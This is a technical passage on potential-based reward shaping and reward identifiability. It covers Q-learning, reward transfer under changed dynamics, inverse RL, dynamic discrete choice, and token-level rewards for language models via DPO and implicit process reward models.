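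In each state s, the learners' estimates differ by Φ(s) for every action. If each learner's choices depend only on the differences between its estimates for different actions, the learners also behave identically. Agents that pick the action with the highest estimate meet this condition, even if they sometimes explore at random, and so do agents that pick actions by a Boltzmann rule.

Training on the shaped rewards in the small environment is therefore like training on the original rewards with initial estimates of -10 at A and 5 at B. With a learning rate of 0.1 and all other estimates starting at 0, we can calculate how many times the agent has to go left before its estimate for left exceeds 1, the true value of going right:

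- initial estimate of 2 at A: 8 times
- initial estimate of 0 at A: 19 times
- initial estimate of -10 at A: 39 times

Because the initial estimate at B is 5, the estimate for going right rises to about 2.4 before falling back towards 1. An agent that usually follows its estimates will therefore go right most of the time and take even longer to try left often enough.

Wiewiora warned that a bad potential could slow learning severely. If initial value estimates are too low, an agent's search for a goal can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, estimates that are too high keep this time polynomial, because the agent lowers its estimates for what it has tried and moves on to something new.

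### The scale and shift of a potential

Müller and Kudenko, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a potential sends a Q-learner in the right direction from the start. If all estimates begin at Q_init, the first update raises the estimate for an action only if

R'(s,a,s') > (1 - γ)Q_init

Steps should meet this condition exactly when they lead to a state of higher potential. Whether this holds depends on the original rewards and Q_init as well as the potential.

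Multiplying the potential by a constant has limited use. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The step into the goal then has a shaped reward of 1 - Φ(s), which should be above the threshold of (1 - γ)Q_init. Steps into other terminal states have a shaped reward of -Φ(s), which should be below it. All potentials must therefore lie between -(1 - γ)Q_init and 1 - (1 - γ)Q_init, a range of width 1.

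Müller and Kudenko instead add b/(γ - 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to the reward of every step that doesn't end the episode. If r is the usual reward per step, choosing b = (1 - γ)Q_init - r removes the mismatch between the rewards and the initial estimates. This shift changes every return by the same constant, so a learner could detect it from exact return labels but not from Boltzmann comparisons. A learner that uses Boltzmann comparisons can therefore choose the shift freely.

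In a test of the formula, an agent had to reach the opposite corner of a grid, with a discount of 0.95. The potential was based on the distance to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. When only the goal gave a reward and the initial estimates were -1, 0 or 1, the formula gave b values of -0.05, 0 and 0.05 respectively. In each case, only the matching value led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps, even though a difference of 0.05 per step does not change which policy is optimal.

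The shift can cause trouble at the end of an episode. In a version of the grid with a reward of -1 per step, the formula gave a b of about 1, which lowered the potentials by about 20. Ending an episode then earned a bonus of about 20, even if the agent had only run out of time. In some of the five runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a place where a previous episode had timed out.

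Müller and Kudenko also tried two standard control tasks with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Cart Pole, an agent receives 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced, so by the formula b should be about -1. Shaping sped up learning when b was 0 or less, but performance stayed close to zero when b was positive. In Mountain Car, an agent receives -1 per step until it drives out of a valley, so b should be about 1. The agent solved the task reliably only when b was 0 or 1, and it learned the best policies when b was 1.

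These results show that shaping can help a lot, but the invariance theorems don't guarantee that it will. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this distinction and describes partial theories of when shaping helps. Laud and DeJong (2003), for example, measured the delay between an action and an informative reward as a number of decisions. If this delay is short, the learning time can depend on the size of a critical region rather than the size of the whole environment. In the small environment, a potential of 2 at A reduces the delay to one decision.

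Even an excellent potential may make little difference to some algorithms. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested shaping in a trading game, using the game's exact optimal values as the potential. It trained five pairs of policies with PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In each pair, one policy was trained on the original reward and the other on the shaped reward, with the same initial weights and market data. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from -5.00 to 8.14, and the payoff rose in only three of the five pairs.

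Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain. But there is reason to expect less from shaping here than in Q-learning, because PPO updates its policy using estimated advantages, and by Lemma B.1 the true advantages are the same with or without shaping. Shaping can help only by making them easier to estimate, but in this experiment it increased the standard deviation of per-step rewards by about 75%.

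## When the learned reward is used in a changed environment

People often want to reuse a learned reward function in an environment other than the one it was learned in. For example, a learner may infer rewards in a simulator and then use them to train a robot in a real building, where the floor is more slippery. In the original environment, all reward functions that fit the same episode returns have the same optimal policies. Whether they also share optimal policies in the new environment depends on what has changed.

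Over n steps, shaping adds γ^n Φ(s_n) - Φ(s_0) to the return. This expression contains the discount, the first state and the last state, but no transition probabilities.

### New probabilities and new start states

Suppose the floor of the small environment is slippery, so going left leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. The original reward for going left is 0 in both cases. With the usual potential of -10 at A and 5 at B, the shaped reward is -9 for reaching A and 4.5 for slipping to B. Under both reward functions, going left returns 1.8 through A and 0 through B, so its expected return is 1.8p.

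Going right returns 1, so left is better if p is above 0.56. If p was 0.8 in the simulator and is 0.5 in the building, the optimal action changes from left to right under both reward functions.

Adding new start states also preserves the equivalence. If episodes can also begin in A, an episode from A returns 2 under the original rewards and 12 under the shaped ones. As before, this shifts every policy's expected return equally. But the shaped returns could mislead someone using them to choose where to start. With a potential of 10 at A and 0 elsewhere, an episode from A would return -8 and one from B would return 0, although the true returns are 2 and 0.

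Both results require rewards that can depend on the next state, and they assume that the changed environment makes no new steps reachable. If p was exactly 1 in the simulator, no episode there slipped to B, so the learned reward for the step to B could be anything.

### Why only shaping is safe under all dynamics

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that only potential shaping is always safe to add. Their theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so a safe extra reward F must preserve the optimal policies for every task reward and every transition distribution, including those in which an action moves the agent between any two states.

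Designers usually know more than this. In a grid, they may not know where the walls are, but they know that the agent can't jump to a distant cell. This knowledge rules out many transition distributions, but *Calculus on MDPs* shows that shaping is often still the only safe addition. Its theorem starts from a list of steps that may be possible and requires F to be safe only in environments whose steps are all on that list. Shaping remains the only safe addition if the list has "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, the list contains different actions that lead to them. The theorem also assumes a discount below 1, bounded rewards and endless episodes, with terminal states modeled as loops.

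The proof again uses a task whose own reward is zero everywhere, so F must keep every policy optimal. F therefore can't depend on the action. Suppose two actions could both lead from s to s' and F were larger for one of them. In an environment where both actions lead to s' with certainty, the other action would then be suboptimal.

For any two endless trajectories from the same state, we can choose an environment in which every step of both is certain. If the trajectories use the same action in the same state to reach different next states, we substitute a distinguishing action, which doesn't change the total of F. The agent can follow either trajectory, and all policies are optimal, so F must have the same total along both. The total therefore depends only on the first state. Setting Φ(s) to minus the total from s gives F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') - Φ(s).

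When the agent's choice of action doesn't affect what happens next, reward additions other than potential shaping can also leave the optimal policy unchanged. For example, if an agent's only action is to toss a coin, an extra reward of 5 for heads isn't potential shaping, but it can't change the optimal policy because the agent has no other action to choose.

The theorem concerns an F that someone might add to any task. For one particular reward function R, other changes can be just as safe, such as doubling R, which never changes its optimal policies. Doubling R is the same as adding F = R, and adding that F to a task whose reward is -R would make the reward zero everywhere, so every policy would be optimal.

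*Calculus on MDPs* also gives a test for whether F is shaping, which compares the discounted totals of F along pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end. If F is shaping, the totals are always equal. Equal totals for all such pairs also imply that F is shaping, provided that any two steps from the same state can each continue for one more step to a common state. In the small environment, the shaped rewards minus the original ones are -9 then 10 on the route through A, and 4.5 then -5 on the route through B. Both discounted totals are 0, so the difference passes the test.

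The shaping ambiguity that exact returns leave on reachable steps is therefore harmless under any new transition probabilities for those steps.

### Changes that break the equivalence

Three other changes can separate reward functions that fit the same returns. The table shows what happens in the small environment without slipping.

| Environment | Original rewards: going left | Original rewards: alternative | Shaped rewards: going left | Shaped rewards: alternative |
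|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1.8 | 1 (right) | 1.8 | 1 (right) |
| discount of 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 (right) | -1.8 | 2.5 (right) |
| episode may stop at B | 1.8 | 1 (right, then stop) | 1.8 | 5.5 (right, then stop) |
| new bridge from B to A | 1.8 | -0.08 (right, then bridge) | 1.8 | 12.52 (right, then bridge) |

The original rewards favor left in every row. The shaped rewards favor the alternative in every row but the first.

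With a new discount γ', the shaping terms no longer cancel, because each potential appears once multiplied by γ and once by γ'. Over an endless episode they add up to

-Φ(s_0) + (γ - γ')(Φ(s_1) + γ'Φ(s_2) + γ'²Φ(s_3) + …)

The agent behaves as if every step into a state s' gave an extra reward of (γ - γ')Φ(s'). In the example, that is 0.3 × (-10) = -3 for reaching A and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for reaching B. Small changes in the discount matter in long episodes. For example, lowering it from 0.99 to 0.95 adds 0.04 × 10/(1 - 0.95) = 8 to the return of an endless episode that stays among states with a potential of 10.

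A new way to stop, such as an emergency stop or a flat battery, leaves the last state's potential in the return, just as a time limit does. Going right and stopping at B adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the return, making it 5.5 instead of 1.

The bridge is a new step, so the old returns contain no information about its reward. Suppose an engineer knows that the true reward for crossing it is -3 and adds that value to the learned function. This is correct if the learned function uses the original rewards, but if it uses the shaped ones, the correct value is -3 + 0.9 × (-10) - 5 = -17. With -3, an agent trained on the shaped rewards crosses the bridge and receives a true return of -0.08 instead of 1.8. The engineer can't calculate the correct value without knowing the potential, which the returns don't determine.

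Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible if the new environment has very different reachable states. The learned rewards there mostly depend on how the algorithm fills gaps in its data.

### Rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour

Demonstrations leave a more dangerous ambiguity. Two common models of an expert are the entropy-regularised policy and the Boltzmann-rational policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s,a)), where A* is the optimal advantage. Either policy determines R up to successor redistribution and potential shaping with any potential (Theorem 3.3 of Skalse and colleagues).

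Demonstrations show the policy only in states the expert visits. The two noisy experts try every action, so they eventually visit every reachable state. Their demonstrations add only the ambiguity that rewards on unreachable steps can take any value. An optimal expert may avoid whole regions, and the rewards there can vary greatly as long as entering those regions does not become attractive.

Successor redistribution is harmless while the transition probabilities stay the same, because it preserves the average reward of every action. If the probabilities change, the averages can become arbitrary wherever the old and new probabilities differ. By Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues, for any choice of numbers L(s,a), some successor redistribution under the old probabilities produces a reward function whose average under the new probabilities is L(s,a) for every such state s and action a.

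To prove this, take one such state and action. Let τ1(s') and τ2(s') be the old and new probabilities of each next state, and let x(s') be the rewards we want to find. They must satisfy two linear equations:

Σ τ1(s') x(s') = Σ τ1(s') R(s,a,s')

Σ τ2(s') x(s') = L(s,a)

The first equation keeps the old average, and the second sets the new one. They could conflict only if τ1 were a multiple of τ2, which would make the two equal because the probabilities in each add up to 1. Since they differ, a solution always exists. Repeating this for every state and action whose probabilities have changed proves the theorem.

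On the slippery floor, suppose the probability of reaching A after going left drops from 0.8 to 0.7. Under the old probability, rewards of 2 for reaching A and -8 for slipping to B have the same average as the true rewards, since 0.8 × 2 - 0.2 × 8 = 0. Under the new one, their average is 0.7 × 2 - 0.3 × 8 = -1. With these rewards, the expected return of going left is now -1 + 0.7 × 1.8 = 0.26, which is less than the 1 for going right, so the agent goes right. Under the true rewards, going left is better, with an expected return of 1.26.

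The returns of individual episodes would have exposed these rewards. An episode that goes left through A would return 3.8 instead of 1.8, and one that slips to B would return -8 instead of 0. Return data would lose this advantage if it included only the average return of each policy.

The theorem describes the worst case, which requires extreme rewards when the probabilities change only slightly. If the probability of reaching A fell only from 0.8 to 0.79, an average of -1 would require rewards of 20 and -80. If the learner keeps all rewards between -10 and 10, this change could shift the average by at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2.

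Assuming that rewards depend only on the state and action rules out successor redistribution, but transfer can still fail. Such a reward function can include the shaping term only as an average over next states, weighted by the old transition probabilities. For going left with p = 0.8, this average term is 0.9 × (0.8 × (-10) + 0.2 × 5) = -6.3. If p then falls to 0.7, the expected return of going left is -6.3 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 12 - 0.3 × 5) = -0.09, and the agent wrongly goes right.

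### Trying to separate reward from shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) tried to remove the shaping automatically in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a policy, while the policy learns to produce steps that look like the expert's. The classifier uses a score of the form

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') - h(s)

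and calculates the probability that a step came from the expert as exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)). The hope is that g will learn the reward and h will absorb the shaping.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, examines when this works. If the policy matches the expert perfectly, the best classifier can only answer 1/2, so exp(f) must equal π(a|s). For an entropy-regularised expert with α = 1, true rewards r(s) and deterministic transitions, this gives

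g(s) + γh(s') - h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') - V(s)

where V is the expert's soft value function. Write u = h - V. Then

γu(s') = r(s) - g(s) + u(s)

The right side doesn't depend on s', so u must be equal at all states the agent can reach from s in one step. If chains of these equalities connect all states, u is a constant c and g(s) = r(s) + (1 - γ)c, so the algorithm has found the true reward up to a constant.

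The 10 by 10 grid without wind doesn't meet this condition. If its cells are colored like a chessboard, all the neighbors of a cell have the same color, so u can have a different value on each color, even away from the goal. Suppose u is 10 on white cells and 0 on black ones, with a discount of 0.9. Then g exceeds the true reward by 10 on white cells and falls short of it by 9 on black ones. These errors cancel as long as the agent has to change color at every step. If the new environment lets the agent wait, it can stay on a white cell and collect an extra 10 at each step.

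Kang concludes that the method needs four conditions: a true reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions, enough connections and data coverage, and training that reaches the exact equilibrium. If any one of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity can return.

The experiments of Fu and colleagues fit this analysis. They learned rewards in a maze and then moved its wall, so the agent had to go round the other side. They also learned rewards from a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. When g depended only on the state, agents retrained on the learned reward did almost as well in the maze as agents trained on the true reward, and the robot learned to move again, though less well than with the true reward. When g could also depend on the action, transfer failed in both tasks.

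Later work has focused on when transfer is guaranteed. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that conditions that guarantee transfer when the learner knows the experts' policies exactly may not guarantee it when the learner has only demonstrations. They gave conditions under which a reward learned from experts in sufficiently different environments transfers to any dynamics, and conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics.

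Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend identifiability results to continuous states and actions. They also prove that for rewards built from features, the squared error in the feature weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations. But they weight this error by how well the demonstrations identify each combination of feature weights. Errors in a combination that doesn't affect the expert's behaviour add nothing to the total, even if that combination would affect behaviour in a new environment. The 1/n rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will transfer.

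### The same problem in economics

Economists have studied this ambiguity for decades in work on dynamic discrete choice. They observe decisions, such as when a company replaces a bus engine, and infer the payoffs that would explain them. In the usual model, each option has a payoff r(s,a) plus a random shock that only the decision-maker sees. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the choice probabilities are exactly those of an entropy-regularised expert with α = 1. Kang proves this equivalence, so one can't tell from observed choices whether a person had private reasons or acted at random.

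Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that choices determine payoffs only up to the average shaping term. They also showed that fixing the payoff of one "anchor" action in every state removes the ambiguity. Suppose action a_0 has a payoff of 0 everywhere. Its choice probability then gives

V(s) = γE[V(s')] - ln π(a_0|s)

where the average is over the next states after a_0. With a discount below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution V. The other choice probabilities then give the Q-values, and subtracting γE[V(s')] from each Q-value leaves the payoff.

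In the small environment, an entropy-regularised expert goes left 69% of the time. Let the anchor actions be going right at s0 and the only available action at each of A and B. Then V is 0 at A and B and -ln 0.31 = 1.17 at s0. The inferred payoffs are 0.8 for left and 0 for the other three steps. The true payoffs are 0, 1, 2 and 0. Both sets fit the expert's choices perfectly.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which behaviour the model can explain. This is true in the original environment, but economists usually want to predict what people would do after a change, such as a new tax. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study which of these predictions can still be made even though the payoffs are unknown. The table shows how much better left is than right under several changes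 to the small environment, assuming that each action keeps its payoff wherever it leads.

| Change | True payoffs | Anchored payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| a subsidy of 1 for going right | -0.2 | -0.2 |
| payoff for going left rises by 50% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| discount falls to 0.4 | -0.2 | 0.8 |
| both actions lead to A | -1 | 0.8 |

The subsidy is safe because it adds the same known amount to the true and anchored payoffs, so the shaping difference between them doesn't change. The percentage rise isn't safe, because a 50% rise adds 0 to the true payoff for going left but 0.4 to the anchored payoff. Predictions for the last two changes fail because the anchored payoffs contain potentials that cancel only under the old discount and transitions. All of these predictions would be correct if the anchor's payoff were 0 in every state, but we can't establish that from the observed choices.

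## When language models are judged on whole answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People who rate answers usually judge only the finished text, and a program that grades a maths problem may check only the final number. Several recent methods still turn such judgements into a reward for each token. The judgements alone can't determine those rewards, because of the same shaping ambiguity as before.

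### Text as a tree

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far. Each action adds a token, and the episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. Because each state includes every earlier token, only one sequence of actions leads to it. The states therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and the finished answers at the leaves.

The discount is usually 1, but Skalse and colleagues assume it is below 1, so their Theorem 3.7 doesn't directly cover this case. However, a shorter proof works for a tree.

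Let r and r' be two token-level reward functions that give every finished answer the same total. For any text s, let Φ(s) be the accumulated difference between them, which is the total of r' from the prompt to s minus the total of r. Adding a token a to s gives a longer text s' and changes the accumulated difference by r'(s,a) - r(s,a). Therefore

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s') - Φ(s)

This is potential shaping with a discount of 1. The potential Φ is zero-initial because nothing has accumulated at the prompt. It is also 0 at every finished answer, since the totals agree there. Conversely, any potential that is 0 at the prompt and at all finished answers leaves the totals unchanged, because the shaping terms cancel.

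A length limit doesn't cause the trouble that time limits did earlier, because the text itself shows how many tokens it contains.

Here are three ways to score the same three-token answer:

| Token scores | Total | Potential after one, two and three tokens, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 5, -7, 3 | 1 | 5, -2, 0 |

In the first row, the whole reward comes at the end, as it does when a program checks the final number. In the second, the first token gets all the reward. In the third, the middle token looks like a mistake. A learner that receives only the total of 1 has no basis for preferring one row over another.

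Other answers that share the opening constrain the scores a little. If a second answer starts with the same token but totals 0, its later tokens must add up to -1 under the second scoring and -5 under the third.

Each unfinished text after the prompt has its own free potential. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token texts. In the 10 by 10 grid, the returns of 260 episodes determined the returns of all the others, but every finished answer ends with a step that no other answer contains, so its total can't be calculated from the totals of other answers. The totals still determine how much better one completion of a text is than another.

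### One constant for each prompt

People often compare two answers to the same prompt instead of scoring them. Even if these comparisons follow a Boltzmann model with known reliability, they cannot determine a constant c(x) added to the total reward of every answer to prompt x. The same is true for any start state whose episodes the judge compares only with each other.

These constants, like others tied to the start state, don't affect policy training. Some algorithms remove them explicitly. GRPO, a common one, samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.

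But the constants make it unsafe to compare scores across prompts. Suppose a developer wants to keep only good answers for further training and discards everything with a score below 0.5:

| Answer | True total | Learned total | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt 1, better answer | 3 | 0 | no |
| prompt 1, worse answer | 2 | -1 | no |
| prompt 2, better answer | -1 | 1 | yes |
| prompt 2, worse answer | -2 | 0 | no |

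The learned totals fit the comparisons perfectly because they differ by 1 within each prompt, and at that gap a judge with β = 1 prefers the better answer 73% of the time. But the filter discards both good answers and keeps a bad one.

The developer could safely keep the best answer to each prompt, or answers that beat a reference answer to the same prompt by some margin. Neither rule shows whether the answers it keeps are good in absolute terms. To determine that, the learner needs data that fix the constants, such as comparisons between answers to different prompts or labels marking each answer as right or wrong.

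### Direct preference optimisation

To train a language model on comparisons, developers can first fit a reward function and then train the model to earn high reward without moving too far from a reference model π_ref. This reference is usually the model as it was before this training. The number β now sets the strength of the penalty for moving away instead of describing the judge, whose reliability is fixed at 1.

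For a prompt x, the policy that best balances reward r(y) against this penalty gives answer y the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when a judge compares two of them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, uses this to skip the first stage. It adjusts the model until the model's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), fits the comparisons.

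The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what each term means. Define the soft value of an unfinished text as

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp((r(s,a) + V(s'))/β)

and let it be 0 for finished answers. The best policy then picks token a with probability π_ref(a|s) exp((r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s))/β). Taking logarithms gives

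β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)

A token's implicit reward is its true reward shaped with the soft value as the potential. A similar link between rewards for whole sequences and soft values for tokens already appears in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018).

Suppose a model can write three answers, ac, ad and be, which are worth 2, 0 and 1. Let β be 1. The reference model starts with a or b with equal probability, and after a it continues with c or d with equal probability. After b, it always writes e. The soft values are

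- after a: ln(½e² + ½e⁰) = 1.43
- after b: ln(e¹) = 1
- at the prompt: ln(½e^1.43 + ½e¹) = 1.24

If all the reward comes with the last token, the implicit rewards are:

| Answer | First token | Second token | Total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 1.43 - 1.24 = 0.19 | 2 - 1.43 = 0.57 | 0.76 | 2 |
| ad | 1.43 - 1.24 = 0.19 | 0 - 1.43 = -1.43 | -1.24 | 0 |
| be | 1 - 1.24 = -0.24 | 1 - 1 = 0 | -0.24 | 1 |

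Every total is too low by 1.24, the soft value at the prompt. This value equals β log Z(x), so it is another constant that can vary by prompt.

Suppose the judge's true rewards were instead 5 for a, -3 for c and -5 for d. The answers ac and ad are still worth 2 and 0. The soft value after a falls by 5, to -3.57, so the implicit reward for a is 5 - 3.57 - 1.24 = 0.19, as before. DPO produces the same token rewards however the judge's reward is spread over the tokens. Many reward functions fit, and the reference model determines which one DPO finds.

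For example, suppose the reference model continues a with c only 10% of the time. The soft values after a and at the prompt fall to 0.49 and 0.78, so the implicit reward for a changes from slightly positive to -0.28, even though the rewards for the whole answers haven't changed.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that the log-ratio can represent the comparisons produced by any token-level reward function, as long as both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. They also point out that adding the same number to all of a language model's logits, its raw scores for the next token, leaves the probabilities unchanged. This number can differ between states, and it acts as the potential.

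### Step rewards from right and wrong answers

A process reward model scores each step of an answer, while an outcome reward model scores only the whole answer. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a process reward model as any function that divides an answer into steps and assigns a reward to each, which makes an outcome reward model a trivial case with one step. This definition doesn't require the step rewards to be correct.

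Correct step rewards take a lot of labour or compute to obtain, because someone has to check every step or a model has to generate many continuations from each one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proposed a less demanding method. They fitted the log-ratio to labels for whole answers, using 33,000 maths problems with eight answers each, and then used the part of the log-ratio that belongs to each step as that step's reward.

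Yuan and colleagues tested the rewards by using them to choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers to problems from the MATH test set, scoring each answer by its worst step. Averaged over the three models that wrote the answers, the DPO version chose a correct answer 50.4% of the time. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling continuations, reached 47.8%. A version of the log-ratio method that needed no pairs of answers reached 48.4% with about one thirty-ninth of Math-Shepherd's computation. Adding step labels to the DPO version did not improve accuracy, but they caution that those labels were noisy.

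Their Proposition 3.1 explains what the partial sums mean. The implicit reward accumulated up to a text s equals

β log E[exp(total/β)]

where the total is the implicit reward of the finished answer and the average is over the ways the reference model could finish s. In the small tree, the sum after a is 0.19, and ln(½e^0.76 + ½e^-1.24) is also 0.19. This identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, because each model's probabilities for the possible continuations add up to 1. It makes the step scores consistent with the model's own totals but can't show that those totals are right.

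The same fact limits what training on right and wrong labels can fix. If every possible answer to an easy prompt is right, they should all score high. But their log-ratios can't all be positive, because the trained model would then give every answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and its probabilities would add up to more than 1. Applying a threshold across prompts therefore requires care even when the model was trained on these labels.

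*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that labels on answers leave the log-ratio's token scores "weakly identified". In principle the log-ratio form removes this ambiguity, because a learner that knew the log-ratio of every possible answer would know the probability of every answer and so of every token. But real data contain only a few answers per problem, and these soon diverge. If no other sampled answer shares the last 480 tokens of a 500-token answer, the label constrains only the sum of those tokens' scores.

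Gao and colleagues therefore score every prefix (an answer's text up to some point) by its log-ratio divided by its number of tokens, and train this score to predict whether the answer will turn out right. In the ideal case, the score estimates the chance of success if the model that wrote the prefix continues it. But their training objective also pushes the scores of successful and failed answers apart, so they treat the result as a score, not an exact probability.

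In these results, choosing the best answer and locating errors in worked solutions are separate abilities, though an outcome label might seem to teach both. The table compares the earlier log-ratio method with prefix scores, using accuracy to measure the first ability and F1 to measure the second.

| Reward model built on | Accuracy, earlier method | Accuracy, prefix scores | F1, earlier method | F1, prefix scores |
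|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

In three of the four pairs, the two are almost equally good at choosing answers but differ clearly at locating errors. This would be expected if the labels determine totals much better than they determine steps. However, the error-locating test used solutions in a different format from the training data, and part of the difference may arise because the earlier method works less well on the new format. Gao and colleagues cite other work, including *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), for the finding that log-ratio rewards generalise worse than ordinary reward models and may rely on superficial features of the wording.

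### Do these rewards help training?

Since a good potential can speed up learning, token rewards could help training even if they reveal nothing about what the judge values.

Gao and colleagues tested this by training four models with GRPO. The percentages are average accuracies on five sets of maths problems:

| Model | Final verdict only | Plus DPO token rewards | Plus prefix-based token rewards | Also updating unsampled tokens |
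|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

The method in the last column also uses the token scores to adjust the probabilities of likely tokens that were not in the sampled answer. The prefix-based rewards raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points, but by at most 0.6 points on the Llama models. DPO token rewards made two of the four models worse, so making rewards dense is not enough by itself to improve a model.

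The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, which learns token rewards from final verdicts while the policy trains. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, PRIME beat training on the verdict alone for both Qwen models but did worse for both Llama models.

Learning the rewards during training adds a risk, because a prefix's chance of success changes with the policy. When Gao and colleagues updated their reward model on Llama-3.2-1B without correcting for the mix of right and wrong answers, its accuracy soon collapsed towards chance, and the policy did worse than with a fixed reward model. One of their corrections adds the log-odds of the prompt's success rate when fitting the scores. This gives each prompt its own baseline, so a score above 0 doesn't mean an answer is probably right.

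Small errors in token rewards can also add up over a long answer. According to the survey, PURE's developers raise a similar concern about their own area of training, arguing that summing imperfect step rewards lets a model exploit steps whose rewards are wrongly high. *LaSeR* (2025) reports that the summed implicit reward grew with length across 32 answers to one competition problem. Wrong answers to reasoning problems are generally longer than right ones, so the sum can favor the wrong answer.

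In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from a reward model that scores whole answers. They divide each answer's score among its tokens using SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. A search procedure then chooses how to weight these estimates and the original end-of-answer reward.

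On a set of helpfulness prompts, ordinary training reached a reward-model score of 5.94 and won 48.7% of comparisons against the untrained model. SHAP alone scored 5.91 and won 54.0%, and LIME alone scored 5.86 and won 54.4%. Combining the two with tuned weights raised the results to 6.58 and 56.3%. Adding a third estimate, based on the reward model's attention, lowered them to 5.74 and 51.0%, so the gain depends on the right mixture.

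Koo and colleagues' method preserves each answer's total reward, so the best policy stays the same. They present it as potential shaping, but they calculate the shares of that total from the finished answer, so the same opening can have different rewards in different answers. No potential defined on unfinished texts allows this.

The difference can matter to a learner that judges each token by the rewards still to come. Suppose two answers share their first token and have totals of 2 and 1. If the first token gets 90% of the credit in the better answer and 50% in the worse one, the last tokens get 0.2 and 0.5. The learner would then prefer the last token of the worse answer, although the totals are correct. True potential shaping prevents this because it gives the first token the same reward in both answers.

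### What a token reward measures

Rafailov and colleagues offer some evidence that DPO can locate the errors in an answer. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry level to management. The implicit rewards changed noticeably at the altered tokens and stayed about the same at most others. They describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

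*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested something similar without DPO training. It gave Llama 3.1 8B a prompt with a user's preference, such as liking mornings, and compared the token probabilities with those under an empty profile. The differences were concentrated on the tokens about the preference.

These results are consistent with the tree proof. If summaries with the wrong salary usually get worse judgements, a text's expected judgement falls when the error appears. A potential based on that expectation falls at the same token, even if the judge assigned no reward to the token itself. The resulting token score measures how much the token changes the expected judgement, which depends on how one assumes the text will continue.

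The small tree shows how much the assumption matters. Each row uses a different potential:

| Potential of an unfinished text | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| average worth if the reference model continues | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| soft value with β = 1 | 0.19 | -0.24 | 0.57 | -1.43 | 0 |
| average worth if the DPO-trained model continues | 0.30 | -0.46 | 0.24 | -1.76 | 0 |
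| worth of the best continuation | 0 | -1 | 0 | -2 | 0 |

In every row, ac is better than be by 1 and better than ad by 2, but the reward for c ranges from 0 to 2. It is 0 in the last row because an ideal writer would have chosen c anyway. Yuan and colleagues show that the soft value always lies between the values of the average and the best continuation, at a point determined by β.

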